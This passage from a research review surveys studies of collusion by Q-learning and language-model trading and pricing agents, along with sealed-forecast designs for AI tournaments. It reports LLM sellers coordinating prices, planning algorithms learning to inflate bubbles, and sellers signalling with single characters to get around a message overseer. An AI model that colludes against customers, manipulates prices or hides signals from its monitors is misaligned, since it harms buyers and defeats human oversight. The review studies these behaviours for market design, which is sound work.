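Heavy noise makes the price trigger useless, but profits still rise. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "over-pruning", in which the algorithms wrongly discard aggressive strategies after bad luck. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

Suppose B buys 125 units, and A is choosing between a cautious order of 125 and a bold one of 166.7. The cautious order earns 62.5 on average and the bold one 69.4, and A's table lists both averages correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores future profits and sets α at 0.1.

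A places the bold order, but noise traders happen to buy 250 units in the same period. They push the price up by another 0.50, and A loses 13.9. The update lowers the bold order's Q-value to 0.9 × 69.4 − 0.1 × 13.9, or about 61.1. That is below the cautious order's 62.5, so A switches to the cautious order. A now places bold orders only in rare exploration, so it rarely gets a chance to correct the mistake.

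Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 250 units instead, A would have earned 152.8, and the bold order's Q-value would have risen to 77.7. That is too high, but A would keep placing the bold order, and its ordinary results would bring the estimate back down. Underestimates aren't corrected this way, and bold orders are affected most because noise changes their profits more. With α at 0.01, as in the study, it takes a run of bad luck, not just one bad period, to make A stop placing the bold order.

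Each algorithm makes a mistake by trading cautiously, but if both do so, the price moves less and both earn more. Dou and colleagues use Fershtman and Pakes's theory of "experience-based equilibrium" here, in which traders have accurate beliefs about the actions they take but may have false beliefs about those they don't.

When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively in a noisy market, its rival lost money but did not respond, and the first algorithm returned to its old order in the next period. The mechanism therefore works even when an algorithm observes only its own profits and has no information about rivals or past prices.

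| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Low noise and many information-insensitive investors | High noise, or few such investors at any noise level |
| Information it depends on | Past prices and values | The algorithm's own profits |
| Response to a rival's larger order | Aggressive trading for about two periods | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
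| Effect of a higher weight on future profits | More collusion | Almost none |

In the noisiest experiment, each algorithm earned about 54.5, which implies a Δ of roughly 0.9. This is well above the 0.68 that random choices would produce, which suggests that the algorithms were biased towards caution.

Hiding rivals' identities would not disrupt either mechanism, since the algorithms never saw those identities. Limiting what algorithms remember might stop the first, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the second by distorting learning further.

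### Who pays, and what happens to prices

The table shows the average profit per period for each of the two algorithms and who paid for it. The market maker roughly broke even throughout.

| ξ | Noise (standard deviation) | Profit per algorithm | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 54 | Lose 108 | About zero |
| 500 | 100 | 54 | Lose 88 | Lose 20 |
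| 500 | 250 | 54.5 | Gain 16 | Lose 125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.54 | About zero | Lose 1.08 |

Collusion accounts for a small part of these losses. In the first market, two fully competitive traders would have taken about 98 from the other investors because they knew more. Colluding raised this by about 10.

The effect on prices is larger. In the earlier example, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way from the average to the true value. At a Δ of 0.75, with both traders choosing the halfway order, the price moves only 58% of the way, which leaves an error a quarter larger than under competition.

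Dou and colleagues use three measures of market quality. Price informativeness compares the variance of informed orders with that of noise orders, and mispricing is the average gap between the price and the value. Liquidity is higher when an extra noise order changes the market maker's own position less. All three measures were worse when there was more collusion, whichever mechanism was responsible. The main harm to a market meant to pool information is that the algorithms know the exact value but leave more of that information out of the price when they collude more.

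### Algorithms that plan ahead

The same researchers next studied whether algorithms can also learn to manipulate prices. Dou's summary of the study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), describes a market with informed speculators, trend-following investors who buy after prices rise, and traders with limited money to correct mispricing. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

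Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy heavily together, trend followers join in, and the price reaches 120. The speculators then sell to the trend followers before the price returns to 110. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is at 120, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. And if someone departs from the plan early, no large bubble forms, which makes the deviation hard to punish.

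The algorithms in the collusion study only react to past results. For this study, the researchers added a planning component that helps an algorithm anticipate how its trades will change later conditions. Goldstein calls this version "coupled Q-learning". When trend-following was strong, these algorithms learned without communicating to create bubbles together and then unwind their positions, using a more elaborate set of price triggers. The simpler algorithms did not produce this pattern.

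Gemini 3 Flash also profited from bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' experiment, but it acted alone and was rewarded only for accurate forecasts. Dou's speculators profit from moving the price and need one another to do it. Both results depend on traders who keep following trends after losing money, whereas real trend followers might give up or learn.

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are "quite credible" as guides to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human subject, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. But an algorithm may still learn something different in a real market because that market differs from the laboratory one. Goldstein also points out that researchers don't have data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet check the experiments' predictions against real trading.

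### When do high profits amount to collusion?

High profits can come from retaliation, poor learning or a restricted set of choices. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tried to separate these explanations in another trading problem. Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price, partly for that period and partly permanently, and both agents sell at the same price.

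If the two agents cooperate, each sells ten units a period, at a cost of about 13 on a holding initially worth 1,000. If they compete, each sells more at the start, trying to trade before the other lowers the price, and both end up with higher costs. The agents see past prices and their own trades, but not each other's trades or remaining holdings.

These agents are neural networks trained with a more modern method, proximal policy optimisation. All ten pairs ended up with costs between the competitive and cooperative levels. To find out what kept them there, the researchers first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule. It found a cheaper plan every time, so an agent could lower its costs by cheating if the other didn't react. The researchers then returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the first sale of the cheating plan. The other agent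 responded to the effect on the price by selling more in periods 2 to 5, while the cheating agent still had plenty left to sell.

Koulouris and Campajola compared the cheat's costs with and without this reaction. In all ten pairs, the reaction cost the cheat more than it had gained by cheating, which meets their first test for calling the behaviour collusive. The retaliating agent did about as well as if it had kept to its normal schedule, but it could have chosen plans that were better for itself and less harmful to the cheat. The researchers take this as a sign of real punishment, though it could also mean that the agent hadn't fully learned to minimise its costs.

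Their second test checks whether the retaliating agent changed the timing of its sales enough to cause the loss. They calculate the largest loss that a given shift in timing could cause, then use it to find the smallest shift that could cancel the gain from cheating. The observed shift was larger in every pair. But passing the first test mathematically guarantees passing this one, so the second result adds no independent evidence.

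The first test held in all 10,000 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the market had almost no price noise, which made the 500 trials for each pair and role nearly identical. The reactions were also small, at hundredths of a unit per period. The study tested one kind of cheating in a two-agent market, and Koulouris and Campajola say future work should try stronger noise, more agents and other deviations.

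During training, sales resembling the cheating plan became more common until around episode 18,000 of 40,000, then declined. Agents may have learned that cheating leads to retaliation, but the researchers also reduced the agents' random exploration over the first 30,000 episodes, which could have contributed to the decline.

### Is it collusion without an agreement?

In a Bloomberg column, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the Wharton paper's use of the term "collusion". He writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

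Part of this dispute is about what "collusion" means. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by departing from that behaviour at the others' expense. Economists have used the word for unspoken coordination for decades. In 1995, Christie and Schultz asked whether Nasdaq market makers had "implicitly" colluded. Whether the law should treat such behaviour as collusion is a separate question.

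Brown's title also makes the substantive claim that the paper describes ordinary trading. Informed traders do normally hold back, as in Kyle's model, but the competitive benchmark already includes this restraint. Δ measures only the additional restraint, which disappeared in the low-noise market when the algorithms couldn't see past prices.

His objection is stronger against over-pruning, where the algorithms don't monitor each other or retaliate, and each makes a mistake that happens to benefit the other. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 experiments on firms setting prices for goods started much of this research, looked for strategies that punish deviations. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion in that sense, but they keep the word because the effects on profits and prices are much the same.

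Some economists take a similar view of simulations generally, mostly of markets for goods, and attribute high profits to failures of learning. *Collusion by Mistake*, a 2024 paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, is one example. Abada and Lambin found that algorithms can earn high profits because they explore too little. Hansen, Misra and Pai obtained prices above the competitive level from algorithms that never learned to punish one another.

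If high profits result from a mistake in learning, a firm with a better algorithm can exploit it. In the earlier table, A could collect its extra 7.8 in every period, because a rival that has over-pruned never responds. Competition to improve software might then remove the problem. Collusion sustained by a price trigger is more durable, because retaliation makes cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues found that an algorithm in their low-noise market could not gain from any small change of strategy, although this falls short of a full equilibrium.

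Too little exploration is unlikely to explain Koulouris and Campajola's results. Their agents kept exploring throughout training and tried selling both more and less than the competitive amount at every step where they had a choice. The agents' joint costs repeatedly came close to the competitive level during training but still moved away from it.

Dou and colleagues reply that most of the sceptical studies use algorithms with restricted abilities, whereas over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning and appears in their own more sophisticated algorithms. But their settings partly support the sceptics. With α at 0.01, each Q-value depends mostly on the last few hundred tries, even after more than a million. In the market with a noise level of 100, a trader that averaged all its results would need only a few thousand trades of each size to learn that somewhat larger orders were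 more profitable. The researchers note that α must shrink towards zero for the estimates to become accurate, but say that firms often keep such settings fixed in practice.

How common over-pruning would be in real markets therefore depends on how carefully firms train and check their algorithms. Dou and colleagues left testing more advanced, neural-network methods to future work. Koulouris and Campajola used such methods, but their market had too little noise to produce the bad luck needed for over-pruning.

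## When do language-model agents collude?

Language models' training text describes cartels and price wars, so the models don't need millions of practice rounds to discover them. They can also message one another, which the small learning algorithms could not do. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models use messages to collude in a market that resembles an order book.

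### Sellers that can message one another

Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, each agent could name a price and offer to trade one lot. The software then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the price halfway between their two offers. Agents saw the waiting orders and past trades, and kept notes between rounds. Their instructions told them to maximise profit and didn't mention collusion.

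In the standard version, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1, and each seller could send the other sellers one message a round. In other versions, the researchers removed the messages, changed the sellers' models, or put the sellers under pressure.

| What the researchers varied | Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Allowed (standard version) | $90.52 | $451 |
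| Messages | Not allowed | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers' models | Five GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Sellers' models | Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| Sellers' models | Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
| Pressure | Overseer reads the messages | $86.24 | $365 |
| Pressure | Chief executive demands high margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Pressure | Both | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to try harder to coordinate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, and the scores were significantly higher when sellers could communicate. Their asking prices also stayed higher and moved closer together. But the difference in trade prices was within the margin of error. Sellers who could communicate earned less on average, though this difference is uncertain too because there were only ten sessions of each kind. They held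 out for prices that buyers often refused. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 80 without messages.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, all ten could trade at any price between $80 and $100. A price above $90 therefore means that sellers gained more from the trade than buyers did, which can happen without collusion.

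GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more, while Claude sellers more readily lowered their prices to make a trade. The mixed group earned the most, but the uncertainty ranges for all three groups overlap.

Pressure had the clearest effect. In the oversight version, sellers knew that another agent was checking their messages and that they could lose their licences for collusion. If the overseer gave the messages its worst score, the software limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as "~" and "↓", but prices fell.

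The chief executive's message told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would "decommission" it if its margins were unhealthy. This raised prices to about $96, and adding the overseer barely reduced them. Each seller could obey on its own by refusing low bids, so the high prices are weak evidence of collusion. They also didn't raise profits, because sellers made so few trades.

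### Newer models in a trading market

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025 and are old by current standards. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, in a repeated version of the Kyle market described earlier, with competing informed traders. Each model saw the last 30 periods and its own notes.

Like Koulouris and Campajola, the researchers test for punishment instead of relying on high profits as evidence of collusion. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Both versions use the same random draws as far as the models' software allows, so a consistent difference is a reaction to the forced trade.

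No trader punished a rival unless instructed to. The traders also earned no more than competitive profits, so they had no cartel to protect. Agents instructed to punish reacted measurably, which confirms that the test can detect punishment.

Some traders nevertheless looked collusive because they followed a fixed rule. In the basic market with two traders, the competitive order is 0.71 units for each unit of value, and the cartel's order is 0.53. If noise trading doubles, both figures double, to 1.41 and 1.06. An agent that always orders one unit per unit of value therefore trades more than the competitive amount in the first market and less than even a cartel would in the second. Several models behaved roughly like this. GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders and traded close to the competitive level in both kinds of market.

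Messages made little difference here either. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed acting together in about 80% of its messages, but it never threatened a rival, and no trader reacted when another stopped cooperating. A stronger model might use messages more effectively.

### What experiments on prices for goods add

Most research on collusion between language models studies agents that set prices for firms selling goods. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that these agents quickly reach prices above the competitive level without being told to. Small changes in the wording of the prompt greatly affected how high prices went, and the agents kept prices up partly to avoid price wars. The study found similar behaviour in auctions.

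These experiments are most relevant to market making, where a trader posts both a bid and an ask and earns the spread between them. A market maker, like a shop, earns more per trade if its rivals also keep their margins wide. An agent betting on an election has no customers to overcharge, and anyone who thinks its price is wrong can trade against it. The sellers in these experiments also know which rival charged which price, while an order book usually shows only anonymous quotes. The conditions that help sellers coordinate may therefore carry over to trading, but the size of the price increases does not.

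Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied several of these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each seller's cost was 1.00 a unit, and a formula divided customers among the sellers according to their prices. Two competing sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. The prompt told "patient" agents to value the next period's profit at 95% of this period's, and "myopic" agents to consider only the current period's profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

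The study measures every price against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, but that benchmark is too high for larger markets. The competitive price p satisfies p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), where s is each seller's share of demand. Solving this gives 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column uses these benchmarks.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over the correct benchmark |
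|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

More sellers seem to make coordination harder, but by less than the published figures suggest. Four sellers took more than twice as long as three to settle, and five never settled. The 1.51 for five sellers is the average of the lowest price at the end of each run, so even the cheapest seller usually charged well above the competitive level. The high result for three sellers may be partly luck, because their monopoly price is 2.00, a round number that language models may choose without working out that it is the most profitable.

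The effects of patience and information follow from the earlier argument about cheating on a cartel. Suppose a seller earns C a period in a cartel, N under competition and D in a period when it cheats. Its rival detects cheating with probability ρ and then competes forever. Cheating doesn't pay if the seller's weight on the next period's profit, δ, is high enough:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

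If a seller earns 3 in a period when it cheats, 2 when both sellers collude and 1 when they compete, collusion lasts only if the seller puts enough weight on future profit. That weight, the discount factor δ, must be at least 0.50 if the rival always detects cheating and at least 0.80 if the rival detects it only a quarter of the time. A myopic seller has a δ of 0, so it always cheats. A seller that can't see its rival's prices is unlikely to detect cheating, which tempts the rival to cheat.

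Hiding one seller's prices from the other had a much weaker effect in a repeat with GPT-5 mini. It lowered the average price set by two patient agents only from 57% to 42% above the competitive level. Both averages are above the monopoly price, so the agents were giving up profit by charging too much, and their high prices are a poor measure of how well GPT-5 mini colludes. Telling the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down sharply, almost to cost when both were patient and equally informed.

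### Mixing models from different developers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether a market operator could prevent collusion by admitting agents built on different models. Four sellers played the same pricing game, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each market ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each mix of models.

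The table gives the average collusion score Δ, which is again 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Markets on the diagonal have four copies of one model, and the others have two copies each of two different models.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
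| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

A market with one seller of each model scored 0.02. GPT's score was negative because its prices averaged 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away, not because competition was fierce.

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both usually lowered their prices over the first 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at a high price, particularly when the other model also stopped changing its prices. In markets with one seller of each model, Gemini's three rivals usually opened lower and pulled its price down, and the average price ended at 1.41, close to the competitive price of 1.33.

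Gemini kept prices high but earned less than its partners. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The lower price won DeepSeek more customers and gave it a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. After period 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts, so DeepSeek could keep this advantage.

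Mixing models had no significant effect overall. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40. After correction for testing seven mixtures, none of them had a significant effect by Lee's main test, although the reduction in the four-model market was barely significant by a second test.

Other studies of mixing different agents have produced conflicting results. Keppo and colleagues found prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level when a language model competed against a Q-learning algorithm, but 21% above it when the 32-billion-parameter model competed against a 14-billion-parameter one. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

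These studies use "diversity" to mean different things. The two DeepSeek models differ in size but learned to reason from the same larger model, so they probably price in similar ways. The Q-learning algorithm jumped between prices and didn't respond to the language model's attempts to hold a steady one. GPT's prices were similarly unstable in Lee's markets, where only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

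The most likely explanation is that agents' pricing behavior matters more than who developed them. Two models that both settle on a high price can coordinate even if they come from different companies, while a model that keeps changing its price can disrupt the others' pricing. Market operators can't tell from a list of developers which kind they have, and a new version of a model may behave differently. Operators still have reason to want a mix of models, because it reduces shared forecasting errors.

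### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers kept prices high but seldom responded to being undercut, so a patient competitor could probably have taken much of their profit. Tran and Yu forced one seller in a two-seller pricing game to cut its price, to test directly whether the other would punish it.

Of nine pricing agents without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only about 37% of it. Even so, prices reached a cartel-like level in only two of its eight sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the open models also wrote about price wars but didn't retaliate, so an agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it will punish.

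The researchers also trained small language models with reinforcement learning. In each training step, a model played eight sessions, and the training made actions more likely if they earned more than the average across those sessions. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned different behavior depending on its rival.

| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Profit when two copies meet | If one copy cuts its price by 10% |
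|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed margin to cost | About competitive | The other ignores it |
| A program that copies the agent's last price | Keep prices high | 1.50 times competitive | The other ignores it, so the cut pays |
| A program that often undercuts | Match the rival's last price | 1.49 times competitive | The other matches it, so the cut loses money |

The last two rows describe the main runs. An observer couldn't tell these pairs apart by their prices or profits, since both normally charge twice their cost. Only the second pair can deter cheating, and it doesn't do so reliably. Of nine training runs against the undercutting program, four produced copies that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and in two of those four the cut was only narrowly unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other copy matched them, because both copies were charging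 slightly more than a monopolist would.

A price war would have deterred the undercutting program and earned the agent more, but the agent tried one only between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. When the researchers inserted price wars into a tenth of its responses, it learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them. Q-learning algorithms, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

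In the trading market, training against copies sometimes taught the model to place orders exactly equal to the asset's value. When noise trading was heavier, this earned it about the same profit as a cartel. But the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader, and its rival didn't react when it deviated from them, so an opponent could exploit the model without retaliation.

Tran and Yu's results with Q-learning traders cast further doubt on the price trigger that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in their low-noise market. In a similar test, the rival responded only weakly to aggressive trading, and cheating was still profitable. With more noise, the rival didn't respond at all, which agrees with Dou and colleagues' account of over-pruning.

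The trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so much larger ones may learn other strategies. But size alone may not be enough, because untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war just as rarely.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) argue in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* that language models collude deliberately. Their agents choose how much to produce, which is somewhat like choosing the size of a trade, and total production sets the price. The agents did well against programs that played competitively, but held back production and raised prices when they met one another. This makes simple incompetence a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the agents punish rivals who produce more, since a rule of thumb can also work well against one opponent and raise prices against another. When the researchers replaced the largest firms with programs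 that chose the most profitable response to recent conditions, prices returned to competitive levels.

### Prompts tuned for profit

Developers increasingly use one language model to improve another's instructions, and this can affect collusion without any change to the model itself. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 sellers compete in four markets for 30 periods each. A model then read their records and rewrote the sellers' shared instructions. It did this three times, and was not allowed to include specific prices or secret signals.

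The revised instructions told sellers to watch the gap between their price and their rival's, follow general price rises, avoid charging the same price, and stop experimenting after a couple of poor results. Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly benchmark. The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets that had not been used to develop the instructions.

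The sellers' total profit didn't change significantly, because GPT-5.2 agents already priced above the competitive level. Optimisation mainly improved stability and how evenly the sellers shared the profit. Both sellers used the same instructions, which the optimiser revised to raise their combined profit. This is more like a software company tuning one product for all its customers than rival firms tuning their own agents. Trading platforms that offer ready-made agents could create the same situation if they use many customers' results to improve a shared prompt.

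### What a market designer can change

| Condition | Evidence that it helps collusion | What a designer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Moderate; five sellers never settled | Who may trade |
| Patience | Moderate; one myopic seller halved the price increase | How often the same agents meet, but not their goals |
| Similar models | Conflicting | Admission rules, if it can verify the models |
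| Equal information | Moderate, but much weaker with GPT-5 mini | What the market publishes |
| Messages | Strong for attempts to coordinate, weak for profits | Its own comments and chat, but not outside channels |
| Memory | Little direct evidence for language models | What it identifies in its records, but not agents' own notes |

Admitting more traders is the most promising of these measures, provided they have different owners. A person who runs five accounts has no reason to make them compete. Attracting traders is harder in a small prediction market, where the possible profit may not cover the cost of running an agent.

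Banning messages between traders seems to do little harm. Agents in Galanis's prediction markets tended to leave their useful facts out of public comments, so those markets would have lost little accuracy without the comments. But agents can still signal through their orders. Agrawal and colleagues note that a seller can lower its price by one cent to signal that it wants to cooperate. A larger minimum price step would make such signals more expensive, but it would also leave fewer prices to choose from, which could help agents settle on the same one.

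Restricting information for only some traders is harder to do fairly. In the fragility study, two patient sellers charged less when only one could see its rival's prices. The better-informed seller used this information to undercut the other, and a market that gave some traders better data would create the same kind of unfair advantage. Hiding the same information from everyone avoids this unfairness, but the fragility study didn't test that with language models.

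Memory may matter most for agents that can retaliate. GPT-5.2 kept files of notes in the test where it punished price cuts, and Tran and Yu can't say whether the notes or the model caused the punishment. Such files belong to the agents' operators, so a market can't delete them. It can only make them less useful by making a rival harder to recognise from one trade to the next.

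## How can forecasts and reasoning be hidden until copying is useless?

The simplest way to stop agents from copying each other's forecasts is for a trusted operator to collect all the forecasts and publish nothing until the deadline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its bot tournaments this way. Each bot submits a probability instead of trading with the others, and Metaculus scores it once the outcome is known.

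### A trusted operator keeps the forecasts

Under its 2024 rules, Metaculus required each bot to explain every forecast in a private note, and published the notes when the question closed. It also hid the community prediction, a summary of everyone's forecasts, while a question was open. Only the forecast standing at the close counted towards the score, which would have encouraged copying without this secrecy, because a bot could have waited for the others and submitted their average at the last moment.

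Metaculus has since shortened the time each question is open, which gives forecasts less time to leak. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament of January to April 2026, which had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, more than 60 of them run by Metaculus. Each question was open for 1.5 hours, compared with 24 hours in 2024. Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts and again scored the ones in place when the question closed. The basic rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) still require a comment explaining each forecast, but don't specify whether the comment stays private until the question closes.

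Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions in a separate, private tournament. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, but the bots could see none of this. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. For a question that resolves Yes, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

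The bots averaged −1.25, with an uncertainty range of −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Bots that copied the professionals exactly would have scored 0. Because the new result is so close to 0, it would be poor evidence of skill if the bots could have seen the professionals' forecasts.

The secrecy covers only what happens inside the tournament. The 2024 rules let bots use public forecasts from other platforms, so a bot could start from a Polymarket price. Hiding forecasts also doesn't make the bots' errors independent. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4.

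Developers also have to trust Metaculus, which can read every forecast and enters bots of its own. Its bots don't compete for the prize money, and there is no sign that it has misused the information. But a contest with more money at stake might need a procedure that prevents even the operator from reading forecasts early.

### Commit-reveal, step by step

Commit-reveal provides this secrecy with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash. In practice, nobody can recover an unpredictable text from its hash or find two different texts with the same hash.

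Suppose agent A puts the probability of an event at 70% in round 12 of a tournament.

1. A generates a long random number, called a salt, and keeps it secret.
2. A combines the round number, its own identifier, the forecast and the salt into one text, and submits the hash of that text before the deadline. Everyone can see the hash.
3. After the deadline, A publishes the forecast and the salt.
4. The tournament's software recomputes the hash and accepts the forecast if it matches the one A submitted.
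5. Once the outcome is known, the software scores the forecast.

A can't change its forecast to 80% after the deadline, because the new text would have a different hash.

Without the salt, rivals could work out the forecast by guessing. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so a rival could instantly compute all 101 hashes and find the match. Bundling seven forecasts into one hash raises the number of possible combinations to about 107 trillion, but a rival that assumes each forecast is within 10 points of the market price has to try only 1.8 billion. A 32-byte salt, the size used in the tournament described below, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

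Agents also need a new salt for each submission. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, explains that without this random value, the same submission produces the same hash in every round. A copier could keep a list of old hashes and their contents, and recognise any that reappeared. Reusing a salt would create the same problem unless the hashed text included the round number.

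The identifier stops a rival from copying the hash itself. Suppose the hashed text contained only the round, the forecast and the salt. Agent B could submit A's hash as its own, wait for A to publish the forecast and salt, and then publish the same values. The hash would match, and B would get A's score. If the hashed text also includes A's identifier, the copy fails because the software checks B's submission using B's identifier, which produces a different hash.

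But the identifier doesn't prove that A made the forecast. *Non-Delegatable Commitments* (Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard commitment scheme lets a participant have someone else both make the commitment and open it. Commit-reveal prevents B from copying A's forecast without permission, but if A shares the forecast before the deadline, each can seal the same number with its own identifier and salt.

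### Foresight Arena's sealed forecasts

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a tournament that uses this procedure on Polygon, a public blockchain. Both work for Devnull, the company behind the tournament. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, chosen for high trading volume and current interest. The agents forecast the outcomes but don't trade on them.

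An agent submits one hash for all its forecasts in the round. At the deadline, the system records the midpoint between Polymarket's bid and ask prices for each question. The agents then publish their forecasts and salts. Programs on the blockchain check the hashes, read the outcomes from the same records that Polymarket uses, and calculate the scores. Anyone can repeat these calculations. A relay service pays the blockchain fees, so entering costs almost nothing beyond running the model.

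The published formula for the hash includes the round number, the forecasts and the salt, but not the agent's address. Agents sign their submissions, which shows who sent a hash but wouldn't stop a second agent from signing and sending the same one. B's trick of copying the hash could therefore work here unless the software rejects duplicates, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov don't mention. Opentensor's design prevents the trick by including the participant's digital signature in the commitment.

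### Scoring skill beyond the market price

Sealed forecasts stop agents from copying rivals, but agents can still copy Polymarket's public price. Foresight Arena therefore measures how much better each forecast was than that price.

It starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome x, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. The Alpha Score subtracts the agent's Brier score from that of the market price b:

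Alpha = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

If the market price is 0.60 and agent A forecasts 0.70, A's Alpha is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the event happens, and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.70, A's expected Alpha is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

In general, if the true probability is q, the expected Alpha is:

(b − q)² − (p − q)²

Expected Alpha is highest when p equals q, so an agent does best by reporting what it believes. If A exaggerated its forecast to 0.80, its expected Alpha would drop from 0.01 to 0. An agent that submits the market price always scores exactly 0. Scoring well is hard, since spotting a ten-point error in the market price yields only 0.01 on average.

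### Fifty rounds with five models

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran five language models through 50 rounds between January and April 2026, for about 350 forecasts each. All five had the same instructions, market data and web search. The models forecast in the last ten minutes before each deadline so that they had the latest news.

The table shows the results. The last two columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score, explained below.

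| Forecaster | Brier score | Alpha (± standard error) | Reliability error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 ± 0.0036 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 ± 0.0037 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 ± 0.0035 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Market price | 0.1995 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 ± 0.0017 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
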